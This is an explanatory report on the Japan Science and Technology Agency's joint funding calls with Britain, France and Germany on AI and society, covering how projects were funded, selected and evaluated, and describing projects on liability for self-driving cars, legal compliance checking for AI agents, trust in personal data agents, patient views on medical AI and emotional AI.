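# The Japan Science and Technology Agency's international joint calls on AI and society

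## What are JST's joint calls, and how were projects chosen and judged?

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is a government agency that funds research in Japan. It funds some of that research with other countries, through competitions called joint calls. Researchers in two or more countries write one proposal, the funders choose the winners together, and each funder pays the researchers in its own country. For example, JST funded Osaka University's part of a joint project on AI in healthcare, and British research councils funded the University of Oxford's part.

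JST has run several such calls on artificial intelligence. In 2019 it ran one with the United Kingdom on AI and society, and one with France and Germany on AI in general. In 2025 it opened another with the UK on "human-centred" AI. These three calls funded nineteen projects, on subjects from legal liability for self-driving cars to sign-language translation.

JST's British partner is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the UK's seven research councils. Two of these councils, the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), joined the 2019 call. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) joined the 2025 call. JST's partners in the three-country call, usually known as the trilateral call, were the French National Research Agency (ANR) and the German Research Foundation (DFG).

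### Where the calls came from

The 2019 UK–Japan call belonged to the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), a part of JST that studies the social side of technology. In 2016 RISTEX opened a funding area called the Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), under Jiro Kokuryo, a professor of policy management at Keio University. JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem* describes HITE's purpose as bringing "thinkers of society and designers of technologies" into contact while the technology was still taking shape. HITE closed on 31 March 2024.

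British diplomats helped bring the funders together. According to the UK Science and Innovation Network's *SIN Japan assists first ESRC-JST Joint Call for £3m on AI*, the network arranged for the acting head of ESRC to tour Japanese funders and universities in December 2017, and AI came up as a shared priority. ESRC and RISTEX then held a workshop in September 2018 with seven researchers from Britain and ten from Japan. The fullest account of what followed is Kokuryo's activity report, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料* (國領, 2023), submitted as HITE was closing. JST extended HITE from six years to eight so that it could host the joint call. The six British-Japanese projects were the last of the 24 research projects HITE funded.

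ANR (2019) traced the trilateral call to a French-German-Japanese symposium in November 2018 that drew over 350 experts. The agencies signed their agreement at the German embassy in Tokyo on 16 April 2019. JST ran its side through its AI research network, the AIP Network Laboratory, and RISTEX was not involved. The 2025 call came from a different part of JST, the ASPIRE programme, which funds joint research with "like-minded countries" and the exchange of researchers.

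The calls differed in large part because they belonged to different parts of JST. RISTEX wanted social scientists, lawyers and philosophers. The AIP laboratory wanted advances in AI methods, and ASPIRE was meant to build lasting networks of researchers.

### Money and odds

| | 2019 UK–Japan call | Trilateral call | 2025 UK–Japan call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 8 May 2019 | 30 July 2019 | 25 February 2025 |
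| Proposals | 31 | 36 | 85 |
| Projects funded | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Success rate | 19% | 25% | 5% |
| Funding | £2.4m and ¥180m in total | about €7m in total | up to £1.5m and ¥280m per project |
| Planned length | 3 years | up to 3 years | 63 months in Japan, up to 5 years in the UK |
| JST's direct cost per project | ¥24m on average | ¥32m on average | up to about ¥215m |

The totals for the first call come from a UKRI press release reproduced in WiredGov's *UK-Japanese projects to explore effects of AI on society and economy* (2020). ISBE's earlier *Pre-call Announcement* gave lower budgets for both sides, £2m and ¥120m. The figures for the trilateral call come from DFG's *Cooperation with Partners in France and Japan* (2020), and those for the latest call from a JST press release (2026).

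Direct cost is the best measure for comparing what JST spent per project, because the headline sums don't all cover the same things. It is the money a team spends on the research itself, before its university takes a share for overheads. 國領 lists direct costs for the six British-Japanese projects that add up to about ¥145m, or ¥24m each. The announced total was ¥180m, and the difference is roughly what overheads would come to. For the trilateral call, the direct costs listed in JST's *Trilateral AI Research* (2024) add up to about ¥291m for the Japanese teams, €2.38m for the German ones and €2.41m for the French ones, which are nearly equal shares.

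The 2025 ceiling of ¥280m includes overheads at 30% of direct costs, which leaves about ¥215m for the direct costs themselves. That is nine times the average HITE grant, but spread over a longer period. Per planned year, the HITE teams had about ¥8m each, the trilateral teams had about ¥11m, and a 2025 team can have up to ¥41m.

Even this overstates the increase in research money. UKRI's *Japan-UK joint call for collaborations in advancing human-centred AI* states that JST expects about 70% of its direct funding to go to building international networks, moving people between countries and giving early-career researchers opportunities. The remaining 30% is about ¥12m a year, close to what a trilateral team had. The two kinds of spending overlap, though, since an early-career researcher on an exchange is presumably also doing research.

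British funding per project also grew. UKRI's £2.4m in 2019 averaged £400,000 for each of the six projects, while the ceiling in 2025 was £1.5m. RESEARCHconnect's *UKRI-JST Launch Joint Call on Artificial Intelligence and Society* gives the limits for the first call as £360,000 to £500,000 per project at full economic cost, which is the whole cost of the work, including buildings and administration. The 2025 ceiling covers 80% of that cost, so the two sets of limits are not directly comparable.

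Larger grants probably help to explain why 85 teams applied in 2025 and only one in twenty succeeded. The topic was also much wider, and EPSRC had £6m, enough for four projects at the maximum grant.

### What the funders asked for

In announcing the 2019 UK–Japan call, JST (2019) wrote that earlier work had revealed differences between "Western modernism and Japanese tradition" in how people think about human autonomy and the relationship between humans and machines. JST therefore wanted British and Japanese researchers to compare the two and work towards forms of governance that both countries could accept. Applicants could propose projects on effects on people and society, on work, skills and education, or on transparency, responsibility and ethics.

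Kokuryo gave the idea a Japanese name, *najimi*, which he translated as "familiarity, or natural fit". *Comments from Jiro Kokuryo, supervisor, on project adoption* (Kokuryo, 2020) describes Britain and Japan as democracies that both value rights and freedom but have different histories and cultures. He hoped *najimi* would convey a Japanese inclination to see people and technology as living together "in conviviality, rather than in hostility". On HITE's pages, he pointed to an older Asian tradition that sees humans as part of the cosmos rather than at its centre.

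This pitch is appealing but slightly awkward as a research brief, because JST treated the contrast between the West and Japan as established, without naming the work that established it, and then asked researchers to compare the two. With careful comparison, researchers might find that the British and the Japanese differ less than JST supposed, or that they differ for reasons that have little to do with tradition.

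HITE deliberately left *najimi* undefined. Applicants wrote their own definition when they applied and another when they finished, because Kokuryo's team thought that the norms of a good society were themselves open to revision. About a third of the projects that had finished by late 2023 described *najimi* as a changing balance that people have to keep maintaining. HITE's final definition, in 國領, follows them. It describes *najimi* as a state in which technical development and the improvement of society go forward together as a matter of course, and people can resolve conflicts between the two or at least have the means to do so. Some of HITE's advisers thought this came close to AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. In English, the 2019 call had described *najimi* as "a familiar relationship between information technology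 and humanity", which HITE later conceded sounded more static than what they had come to mean.

ANR, DFG and JST's *Trilateral Call for Proposals on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019) starts from the claim that the three countries "share the same values" and aims to strengthen "trust, transparency and fairness" as well as the performance of AI. Most of the text is about technology. Three of its four example themes cover machine learning, knowledge representation, and complex tasks such as computer vision and speech. The fourth covers human-centred approaches, including AI ethics and the European Union's data protection law. Companies could not receive funding. Partners from outside the three funders' schemes could join if they brought their own money and the team had a plan for carrying out the project without them.

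By 2025 "human-centred" had moved into the title of the call, *ASPIRE 2025 Japan-UK joint call for collaborations in Advancing Human-Centered AI* (2025). The theme was AI, data science and robotics that would contribute to "productivity, growth and social good", and the suggested topics were next-generation AI, robotics, health, and human-computer interfaces. The call also opened the Japanese side to researchers employed by companies. The social sciences, which had been the main focus in 2019, no longer had a theme of their own, though some winning teams include them. For example, the team working on sign language lists sociolinguistics among its methods.

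### How the panels chose

For the 2019 UK–Japan call, JST first screened the proposals on paper and interviewed applicants in Japan. Of the 31 teams, 29 reached interview, and all 29 went on to a joint board in London. Each country supplied four assessors and a chair. The British assessors came from the universities of Bristol, Glasgow, Edinburgh and Oxford. The Japanese assessors were Kokuryo, his deputy Hideaki Shiroyama and two of HITE's advisers, with a chair from outside HITE.

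The trilateral call had one round. The three agencies jointly nominated a panel of experts, and at least three panel members had to assess each proposal in writing. Besides scientific quality, the criteria included what the collaboration would add beyond three separate national projects and what it offered early-career researchers. Four reviewers from each country met online on 2 September 2020 to go through all 36 proposals. The agencies had agreed to fund a project only if all three wanted it.

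EPSRC led the assessment in 2025. Independent experts reviewed each proposal, applicants could respond to the reviews, and a panel then ranked the proposals. JST interviewed the Japanese leaders of the top-ranked teams before the final decision. JST published six criteria, including the partnership between the two countries and the training and exchange of early-career researchers. JST's criteria don't include ethics, but UKRI counted it as an assessment area and gave applicants up to 500 words to set out the ethical issues their work might raise.

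The pandemic delayed projects in both 2019 calls. The British-Japanese teams began work in January 2020 and took three to twelve months longer than planned, and the last finished in December 2023. The trilateral teams started in December 2020 instead of April because the agencies had to postpone the selection meeting. Some of these teams continued into the 2024 financial year.

### Who judged the results

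When a HITE project ended, HITE's own supervisor and advisers wrote its final evaluation, which included an overall grade, praise and requests. For the healthcare project, JST's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2024) concludes that the team achieved sufficient results. The evaluators praised the panel of patients and citizens that the team set up to discuss medical AI, and asked for more analysis of whether others could reproduce the model elsewhere.

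But the evaluators had a stake in the results. Four of HITE's managers had sat on the board that picked the projects, and HITE's reputation depended in part on how the projects turned out. HITE appointed two evaluation specialists in February 2020, but one left in March 2023, before five of the six British-Japanese projects came up for evaluation. HITE's good grades therefore carry some weight, but less than its criticism.

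A more independent group, RISTEX's eight-member evaluation committee, judged HITE as a whole. Its members included academics, a physician and a journalist, and none had a stake in the area. In its report, JST's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価報告書* (2024), dated 15 April 2024, the committee praised the British partnership. It called the path from a joint workshop to a joint call ideal, highlighted the joint board as a step that no earlier RISTEX area had taken, and urged RISTEX to use the experience in other programmes.

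The committee was praising the procedure, though. Its report is good evidence that the two countries' funders worked well together, but very little evidence of the research's quality. The committee heard Kokuryo on 18 January 2024, the same month in which HITE planned to evaluate five of the six projects, and the evaluation of the healthcare project came out only in May. The report discusses none of the six by name.

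The committee was less positive about HITE's wider aims. HITE had promised a "co-evolution platform", a lasting means for technologists and society to shape each other, and eventually declared that it was itself the platform. The committee replied that the goal had never been concrete enough to judge whether HITE had met it. The existing platform was a prototype, with no clear prospect of surviving HITE's closure. The committee also could not tell from Kokuryo's report how HITE weighed the outcomes of individual projects. It regretted that HITE had done so little on generative AI, which took off after the last projects had been chosen.

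In HITE's own survey in late 2023, 11 of the 16 project teams that replied told 國領 that their research would not have happened without HITE. Eight teams did not reply, and grant-holders are likely to judge their funder favourably. UKRI's *Fund for International Collaboration (FIC)* (2025) presents the final evaluation of the fund that paid for UKRI's share, but the evaluation covers the fund as a whole.

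The trilateral call has the weakest public record of the three. The nine teams wrote their own final reports, each with a section on the project's "remarkable" achievements, and the agencies added a page or so of comments. In JST's report, ANR wrote that the projects had made "actual advances in the state of the art" in areas such as computer vision and language processing, and praised the partners' close collaboration. DFG thought the call was timely because it focused on trust, transparency and fairness. That description fits the call's stated aims better than its funded projects, which include work on ocean data, robot hands and drug side effects.

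JST's comment was mostly about administration. JST was pleased that the three agencies had agreed on a common format for applications and reports, and hoped that other international programmes would adopt it. It also thanked outside evaluators for judging the projects at the end, but their verdicts are not in the published volume, which consists of the teams' reports and the agencies' comments. None of the agencies offered any criticism or mentioned a second trilateral call, though DFG called the partnership a cornerstone for "shared future endeavors".

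As for the four teams chosen in the latest call, JST's funding runs until March 2031, so any final assessment is years away.

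## Who answers for harm done by AI, and can AI be made to obey the law?

Four of the nineteen projects dealt mainly with law. Two, both British-Japanese projects from the 2019 call, looked at how legal systems should respond to AI. The other two try to build legal rules into the software itself, and the computer scientist Ken Satoh led the Japanese side of both.

### An accident with two causes

"Rule of Law in the Age of AI" ran from January 2020 to September 2023 under Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, and Phillip Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University. Inatani was interested in accidents that a person and an autonomous machine cause together. Suppose a car has driven itself for a year without trouble while its owner sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Then the car misreads a junction, the owner reacts too late, and the car hits a cyclist.

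Under fault-based liability, a court looks for someone who could and should have acted differently. JST's *Rule of Law in the Age of AI* explains that British and Japanese lawyers both start from the idea of an independent human being who exercises free will. In his final report on the project (2023), Inatani argued that this leaves a court with two bad options when a self-driving car causes harm. It can blame the owner, who stopped watching after the car drove flawlessly for a year, but that amounts to ordering him to resist an influence he isn't aware of. Or it can blame the designers for failing to predict how the car would change its users, but Inatani thought such prediction impossible with current technology. If the law punishes people for what they could not foresee, he expected users to avoid such machines and companies to stop developing them.

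One of the project's experiments supports the first half of this argument. Inatani's group worked with cognitive psychologists on the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. The group concluded that the better an autonomous machine performs, the harder it is for its user to manage the remaining risks. If so, a law that relies on a human supervisor will become less effective as machines improve.

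Inatani overstated the dilemma, though. Product liability and compulsory motor insurance already compensate many accident victims without proof of carelessness. His argument is strongest for criminal law, the subject of much of his writing, because punishment there usually depends on blame.

### Agile governance

Inatani bases his alternative on a theory of institutions from the economist Masahiko Aoki and the philosopher Francesco Guala. In this theory, society resembles a repeated game. People watch what others do and what the law punishes, form beliefs about how the world works, and act on them. Others watch those actions, and over time the shared beliefs become norms. Autonomous machines are part of the game because their behaviour also changes what people believe and do. Lawmakers therefore can't settle the right relationship between people and machines in advance, because the people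 themselves will change.

Agile governance is a way of making rules under these conditions. Regulators set provisional rules, watch what happens, and keep revising both the rules and the technology. In the car example, they might allow the car on the road under a temporary standard and collect data on near misses. After the accident, they would examine the software, the warnings and the owner's attention together, and change whichever would do the most good. Inatani contrasted this with the European Union's approach, which he said starts by fixing an ideal of the human being and then uses law and ethics to make technology fit it.

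This kind of governance also needs different liability law. A court that follows one chain of causes to a single culprit has little reason to examine the rest of the system. Inatani therefore wanted governments to reform regulation, penalties and liability together.

Kokuryo and his advisers raised an obvious weakness of this approach in their evaluation of May 2024. Companies keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders often can't check them. Developers who expect to fix problems later may also take less care at the start, and the evaluators asked for safeguards against this. The objection is serious because lessons from the first accidents come too late to protect the people hurt in them.

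### Whom people blame

The pandemic prevented the team from putting volunteers in driving simulators as planned, so a group under the roboticist Minoru Asada at Osaka University worked with Cardiff on online surveys instead. About 3,000 members of the public answered questions about responsibility and trust involving self-driving cars and human drivers in various situations.

British respondents traced accidents involving self-driving cars to a few fairly clear causes and expressed relatively little blame overall. Japanese respondents also pointed to less obvious causes and expressed more blame overall. Inatani linked this to earlier research that describes Western thinking as analytic and individualist and Eastern thinking as holistic and relational. He saw a risk that the British would deal badly with accidents that arise from a whole system, and that the Japanese would use hindsight to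 blame someone too harshly.

That is a lot to base on the survey. Inatani's final report doesn't state how many of the 3,000 respondents came from each country or how large the differences were, and he only suggests hindsight as an explanation for the Japanese result. The report gives more detail on two questions about Japan, which asked people to imagine large numbers of fully self-driving cars arriving on the country's roads within a year. Older people were more likely to rate their chance of using one at zero out of ten, though many people of all ages chose the middle of the scale. Trust ratings also clustered around the middle, with little difference by age. Asada's group saw this as a typically Japanese preference for moderation, but people who have never used a self-driving car might choose the middle because they don't know.

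Later experiments by the joint team found a much smaller gap between the two countries. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues showed people animations of a cyber attack on a self-driving car. In the first of three experiments, 163 British participants saw different combinations of the car's security rating and the company's response to the attack. Trust in the car and the company fell sharply after the attack, and fell further when the company responded badly. The pattern was largely similar in Britain and Japan. This makes a general contrast between the two countries harder to defend, though it doesn't refute the survey, which asked about the causes of accidents.

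The project's anthropologists were wary of that contrast too. Hirofumi Katsuno of Doshisha University and Daniel White of Cambridge studied companion robots in Japan and a memorial service for robot pets. They found that owners enjoyed blurring the line between object and living thing, though Katsuno pointed out that companies design robots to produce these feelings. Both also questioned the simplified ideas of culture that AI researchers use.

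Two further studies compared how much people blame humans and machines, with seemingly opposite results. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai, Miyake and colleagues had Japanese participants play a repeated game with a human, a robot or a computer. In each round, both players chose whether to ask for a large reward or give way. If only one asked, that player took the reward, but if both asked, they paid a fine, and if both gave way, they got nothing. The researchers rigged the game so that the participants lost, then asked them whose fault it was. Participants blamed human partners more than machines, and it made no difference whether the machine was a robot or a computer. The sums were at most several hundred yen, so the result may not apply to serious accidents.

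Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), found that people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted it less. Participants read stories in which the car or the driver crossed a line in the middle of the road, for instance to avoid a pedestrian. In the first experiment, 129 British residents read about crossing a broken line, which is legal if the driver judges it safe. In the second, 152 read about crossing solid double lines, which is illegal. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference between the car and the human driver depended on how urgent the situation was.

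Expectations may explain both results. Kawai's team concluded that participants had expected a human partner, but not a machine, to give way sometimes. Zhang's team predicted that a car breaking the rules would seem especially abnormal, because people think of computers as following rules. If blame depends on what people expect of machines, blame will probably shift as people get used to them. That would give some support to Inatani's view that lawmakers should keep liability rules open to revision.

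### From theory to policy

Japan's economy ministry proposed agile governance in a series of three reports called *Governance Innovation*, the third of which cites one of Inatani's papers on the liability law that agile governance would need. The Digital Agency then adopted agile governance as one of its digital principles. According to Inatani, the G7's digital ministers also accepted the need for it in a statement.

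Kokuryo and his advisers called the project's contribution to the theory behind the ministry's reports a notable achievement, and credited the project with proposing agile governance itself. Inatani claimed less, writing that the ministry's reports had proposed it and that his project had supplied part of the theory. His influence seems real, but he was a member of the ministry's study group, so its citation of his work is weaker evidence of that influence than a citation by a group he didn't belong to.

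The evaluators were less satisfied with the project's central task. They found that the team had not yet integrated its mathematical models with its concrete legal proposals, and that the principles for dividing liability, which the project had promised in its title, needed more work. Inatani had judged this goal fully achieved, but conceded that the team had not built a model precise enough to predict a policy's effects, partly because the pandemic had limited its experiments. The team got as far as trial simulations, which included a variable for how much unintended behaviour people will tolerate from a machine.

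The project listed four peer-reviewed articles, three by the anthropologists and one by Asada's group. Inatani's legal papers appeared in a Springer book and in journals without peer review, which is common in law. The project's strongest academic evidence is therefore about how people relate to robots, although its policy influence came from legal theory.

RISTEX has since funded a follow-on project under RInCA, its programme on the ethical, legal and social issues of technology. The new project studies close relationships between people and "cohabiting robots", and how law and ethics should change alongside the technology. It builds more directly on the anthropologists' work than on the unfinished liability rules. Kyoto University's joint research centre on law and policy has taken over the original project's network of lawyers and officials, and may be a better place to finish those rules.

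### AI inside the legal system

The other British-Japanese law project, "Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence", was about the legal system's own use of AI. Mihoko Sumida of Hitotsubashi University and Simon Deakin of the University of Cambridge led it from January 2020 to December 2023. In the announcement that WiredGov reproduced, UKRI described the project's subject as the consequences of introducing AI into the Japanese and British legal systems, and asked whether AI could make legal decisions.

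Inatani asked how a court should judge a machine's part in an accident, but a court that uses AI has to answer for the machine's part in its own decisions. The two teams launched their projects in Tokyo in January 2020, together with PATH-AI, a project on privacy and trust.

### Checking every step against the law

Satoh's first project, Research on Real Time Compliance Mechanism for AI (RECOMP), aimed to find a way to make software follow existing law. It received ¥46.9m in direct costs, the largest Japanese grant among the nine trilateral projects. Satoh, then at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, worked with Adrian Paschke of the Institute of Applied Informatics in Germany and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University in Paris.

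RECOMP was designed for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of actions. In JST's report on the trilateral call, the team describes a loop with four steps:

1. A planner breaks the goal into smaller tasks and lists the sequences of actions that are physically possible.
2. A legal checker removes every plan that breaks a legal rule.
3. An ethical checker ranks the remaining plans.
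4. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan and returns to the planner with updated information.

Legal rules are therefore "hard constraints", which no plan may break, while ethical rules are "soft constraints" for choosing among lawful plans. The ethical checker ranks the plans on each of several criteria, then combines the rankings with voting rules, as if each ranking were a ballot. Designers can give some criteria more weight.

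Suppose a hospital's agent must give a clinical study data about a patient, Anna, and her consent is the only legal basis for sharing it. The planner finds three plans. The agent could send Anna's full record to the study, send only her blood results, or send the full record to both the study and a drug company. Anna never agreed to share anything with the drug company, so the legal checker removes the third plan. Sending only the blood results is better for her privacy, but the full record is more useful to the study. If the designers have given privacy more weight, the agent chooses to send the blood results and starts by copying them into a file.

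Then Anna withdraws her consent. The agent hasn't sent the file yet, so the planner draws up new options. The agent could send the file anyway, keep it in case she changes her mind, or delete it and tell the study team to find someone else. The legal checker removes the first two, and the agent deletes the file. An agent that checked the law only once, at the start, would have sent Anna's data after she withdrew consent.

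To make this possible, the software has to represent how an event changes what people may do. Paschke's group first encoded terms from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in OWL, a standard computer language for describing concepts and how they relate. It then used an extension of OWL to describe changes in permissions and duties, such as those that follow when someone withdraws consent.

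The German team built prototypes for two uses. With the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, it worked on a data wallet, in which people store their personal data and control who can use it, and added checks for GDPR compliance. This work won a prize at an international competition for rule-based systems in 2022. With Leipzig University's medical department, the team modelled access to data in hospital systems and clinical trial databases, and built a proof of concept. The three national teams described the combined system in a joint paper in 2023.

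These prototypes show that programmers can turn at least some data protection rules into working checks. They provide much less evidence that the checks are reliable. In JST's report, the team gives no error rates for the legal checker and describes no routine use in a hospital. Even a perfect loop would have limits, because some actions can't be undone. If Anna had changed her mind a minute after the agent sent the file, the agent could at best have made a new plan and asked the study to delete it.

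Translating the law into code is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues point out that lawmakers often write traffic rules vaguely on purpose, so that people can apply them to many situations. What counts as "dangerous driving", for example, depends on the circumstances. Data protection law has similar terms, and a programmer who encodes one has to settle in advance what a judge would normally decide case by case.

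Hard constraints can also produce bad results when the rule is clear. Zhang's team gives the example of an ambulance stuck in heavy traffic. Many human drivers would cross a solid line to let it through, but a car that follows the rules strictly would stay where it was. RECOMP's legal checker would remove the plan to cross the line before the ethical checker could account for the patient in the ambulance. Programmers could add an exception for ambulances, but they would have to anticipate it and every other exception. However, people in Zhang's experiments judged self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers for breaking the law, which is a reason to put the law first.

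### Learning from past violations

Satoh's second project, NeSyDebates (short for "neuro-symbolic debates"), is meant to reduce the work of writing rules by hand. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbols and rules that a person can read. JST and EPSRC chose the project in January 2026 as one of the four in the latest UK–Japan call. Francesca Toni, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, leads the British side.

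The project focuses on generative AI, which produces text and images. JST's announcement of the funded projects mentions false information from language models and prompts that people use to obtain personal data unlawfully. The planned system would take written accounts of cases in which someone broke a law, regulation or policy, and extract the arguments about why the conduct was wrong, in a form that a computer can process. It would then apply those arguments to new cases to detect, explain and prevent possible violations.

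For instance, a past case might concern a fake photograph of a real person. The argument against the photograph could be that the person was recognisable and had not agreed to it, and a counterargument might be that it was obvious satire. When a user asks an image generator for something similar, the system could check whether each argument applies and which one is stronger. If it blocked the image, it could also explain why.

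NeSyDebates differs from RECOMP mainly in that it is supposed to extract legal concepts and rules from cases automatically, whereas RECOMP's researchers encoded them themselves. It would also check a generative model's output, while RECOMP checks an agent's plans. The researchers intend to test NeSyDebates on legal documents that language models process and on image generators that people use online.

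Learning from cases could help with vague rules, since past decisions show how people have applied them. But if the software misreads a case, it may extract a bad argument and apply it many times. Cases of violations also show more about what is forbidden than about what is allowed, so a system that learns mainly from them could become too strict. Readable arguments should make such mistakes easier to find, if someone with legal knowledge checks them.

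## What shapes trust in AI in Japan and Britain?

The other four projects of the 2019 UK–Japan call were about how far people will accept AI in their lives. They covered personal data, hospitals, machines that read emotions, and housework. All four teams set out to compare Japan with Britain, but only the housework team produced a substantial comparison. Its results suggest that the gap between the countries depends a good deal on gender and age.

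### Trust and trustworthiness

PATH-AI ran from January 2020 to March 2023 under Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London. They wanted to know how people in different cultures could come to trust AI with their data and decisions.

Trust is a relationship in which one party relies on another. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A system can easily be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse. For example, a patient may trust a diagnostic program that makes frequent mistakes, or refuse to use a very accurate one.

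In *PATH－AI*, his final report on the project, Nakagawa noted that people in Japan often use "trust" when they mean "trustworthy". He also described how users come to trust AI in practice. To hold anyone accountable when an AI system causes an accident, people need an explanation of what the system did, a clear idea of who is responsible, and a way to compensate the victims. Few users can judge whether all of this is in place, so they decide to trust the system for now and use it. Nakagawa thought they look mainly at the company behind it, and ask whether its systems have failed before and whether it paid for the damage.

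If he is right, engineers can make a system more trustworthy without making people trust it more. Reputation can also mislead, because a company with a clean record may release a new system much riskier than its old ones.

### An agent that acts for its user

Nakagawa's team applied these ideas to the "personal AI agent", a program that manages someone's data and deals with companies on their behalf. Nakagawa drew on a 2019 report on ethical design by the IEEE, an engineers' association.

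Suppose Yuki is willing to share her location with companies that delete it within a month. Before she uses a new taxi app, her agent checks the company's terms and finds that it keeps locations for a year. The agent can refuse, look for a similar service with better terms, or accept a compromise within limits Yuki has set.

The agent could also act when Yuki can't, for instance if she is ill or has died. After her death, it could keep applying her rules to her photographs and messages. But she could no longer change her mind or correct the agent's mistakes, and companies might want to use her data in ways she had never considered. Nakagawa's team set out to identify the legal problems and to find out whether people would accept such agents.

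In their May 2023 evaluation, Kokuryo and his advisers singled out the work on personal agents as an important reference for later research. They were less sure about the team's surveys asking the public and experts whether society would accept the agents. The team had not yet fully explained where the two groups differed.

When the pandemic began, the team added a study of contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone infected. The study covered Japan's COCOA and the NHS COVID-19 app used in England and Wales. The apps suited research on trust because they work only if many people install them and report their infections. The evaluators praised the team for adapting.

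PATH-AI had twelve strands, including a review of AI ethics guidelines and a study of aesthetic taste. The evaluators found interesting results in each, but thought the team had not connected them. According to its Japanese title, the project aimed to find a way to achieve privacy, agency and trust "across cultures", but the evaluators could not find a clearly stated answer. They suggested separating what happens on global platforms from what each country's laws control. They also complained that the team tended to treat AI as a single thing, and wanted a checklist developers could use.

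The evaluators credited the project with passing its results to government committees, including one on AI at Japan's communications ministry. As with Inatani's work on agile governance, this is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because Nakagawa and two colleagues had already sat on that committee when it wrote its 2019 guidelines.

### What patients want from medical AI

Beverley Yamamoto of Osaka University and Jane Kaye of the University of Oxford led the healthcare project from January 2020 to December 2023. They wanted to find lasting ways to give patients, the public and hospital staff a say in how hospitals use AI.

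Each team recruited a panel of patients and citizens to help design the research and comment on the results. British medical researchers often work with such panels, so Kaye's team could use an established recruitment system. It interviewed ten people and chose six, four of them patients with long-term illnesses. Such panels are much rarer in Japan, and Yamamoto's team had to write its own procedures, according to her final report, *ヘルスケアにおけるAIの利益をすべての人々にもたらすための市民と専門家の関与による持続可能なプラットフォームの設計*. The team accepted all eleven applicants, though one later dropped out.

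At online workshops in February and April 2021, the Japanese panel wrote down 108 hopes and worries about AI in healthcare and sorted them into groups. The largest group, with 14 notes, was about better hospital management, and the next largest, with 13, was about care becoming worse. There were 57 worries and 51 hopes, which Yamamoto's team took as a sign of a slightly negative view. A difference of six notes is weak evidence for this, since someone who writes down two small worries and one large hope may well be in favour of AI. *Perspectives on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Katirai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), which published the workshop results, cites a review of 23 earlier studies with similarly mixed findings. Patients and the public in those studies were generally positive but had many reservations and preferred human supervision.

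The British panel worried more about algorithms that reinforce social prejudice, while the Japanese panel worried more about gaps between regions and between hospitals. This may reflect real differences between the two societies and their health systems, but the teams also ran their workshops differently, and Yamamoto's team pointed out that the panels differed in their experience of medical research. One panel had only six people and the other eleven, so one or two outspoken members could also have made the difference.

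The Japanese team then tried a more systematic method called Q-sorting, in which participants rank statements against each other. Suppose two patients both think that doctors need training before they use AI, and that AI could prevent mistakes. Both would tick "agree" twice in an ordinary survey, but a Q-sort makes each patient decide which statement matters more, so it can reveal a difference between them.

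Natsuko Yamamoto, Kogetsu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *医療へのAIの導入に対する人々の価値観を評価するQ分類法の設計*. They collected about 200 statements from the panel, Twitter, focus groups and earlier research, and cut them to 39. Participants sorted the statements, each on a card, into three piles by importance, then placed them in columns from +4 to −4. Each column had a fixed number of spaces, with more in the middle than at the ends, so nobody could rate everything as very important. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group people who had ordered the cards similarly.

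At first the team reported two types of people, cautious and proactive. In May 2024 Kokuryo and his advisers called Q-sorting a very useful method but thought that two types were too coarse. The 2026 paper has three:

- Cautious people want training, maintenance and safeguards in place before hospitals adopt AI.
- Hopeful people expect AI to improve care and ease staff shortages, but want to balance it with conventional medicine.
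- Individualists think that those who want AI should use it, and that hospitals should start with whatever is practical.

The extra type only partly answers the criticism. Of the 26 complete sorts, 23 came from members of the public and three from medical staff at Osaka. Eight of these people don't closely fit any of the three types. The sorts date from a pilot in December 2023, and the team has not run a larger study. The cards may prove more useful than the types. Anyone can download and edit the cards, and a session needs only about ten people, so a hospital could use them to find out where its staff and patients are likely to disagree.

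The British team never carried out the work package that included Q-sorting, so there are no British sorts to compare with these. Yamamoto's team admitted that it had not fully met its goals for comparing the two countries or for designing a platform based on that comparison. The evaluators also found much of the discussion too hypothetical, and wanted to know which worries a good explanation could relieve. They thought the project was fortunate that its Japanese panel was keen to learn about medical AI. That keenness also makes the panel a poor guide to what most Japanese patients think.

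### Machines that read feelings

Emotional AI is software that tries to detect and assess people's emotions. JST's *Research and Development Project Post-Evaluation Report* (2024) lists the signals the software can use, including tone of voice, choice of words, heart rate, sweating, eye movements and the way a person walks. A call centre, for example, can use the software to monitor the mood of callers and staff.

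Peter Mantello of Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University and Andrew McStay of Bangor University studied how people could live "ethically and well" with emotional AI. Their project, Emotional AI in Cities, ran from January 2020 to September 2023. In his final report, *Emotional AI in Cities*, Mantello argued that the technology is unusually invasive because it collects signals that people give off without meaning to. He also thought the science was shaky, because leading companies still rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that emotions are universal, which Mantello called discredited. If he is right, a program designed for Western users may misread a worker in Tokyo.

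Mantello thought that monitoring an office worker's feelings could be intrusive, but that monitoring a firefighter's heart rate could save a life.

His team commissioned two national online surveys in Japan, one on emotional AI in general and one on its use in healthcare. Each required at least 2,000 complete responses, including at least 400 from each age group from the twenties to the sixties. The questionnaire had 94 questions, most of them on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

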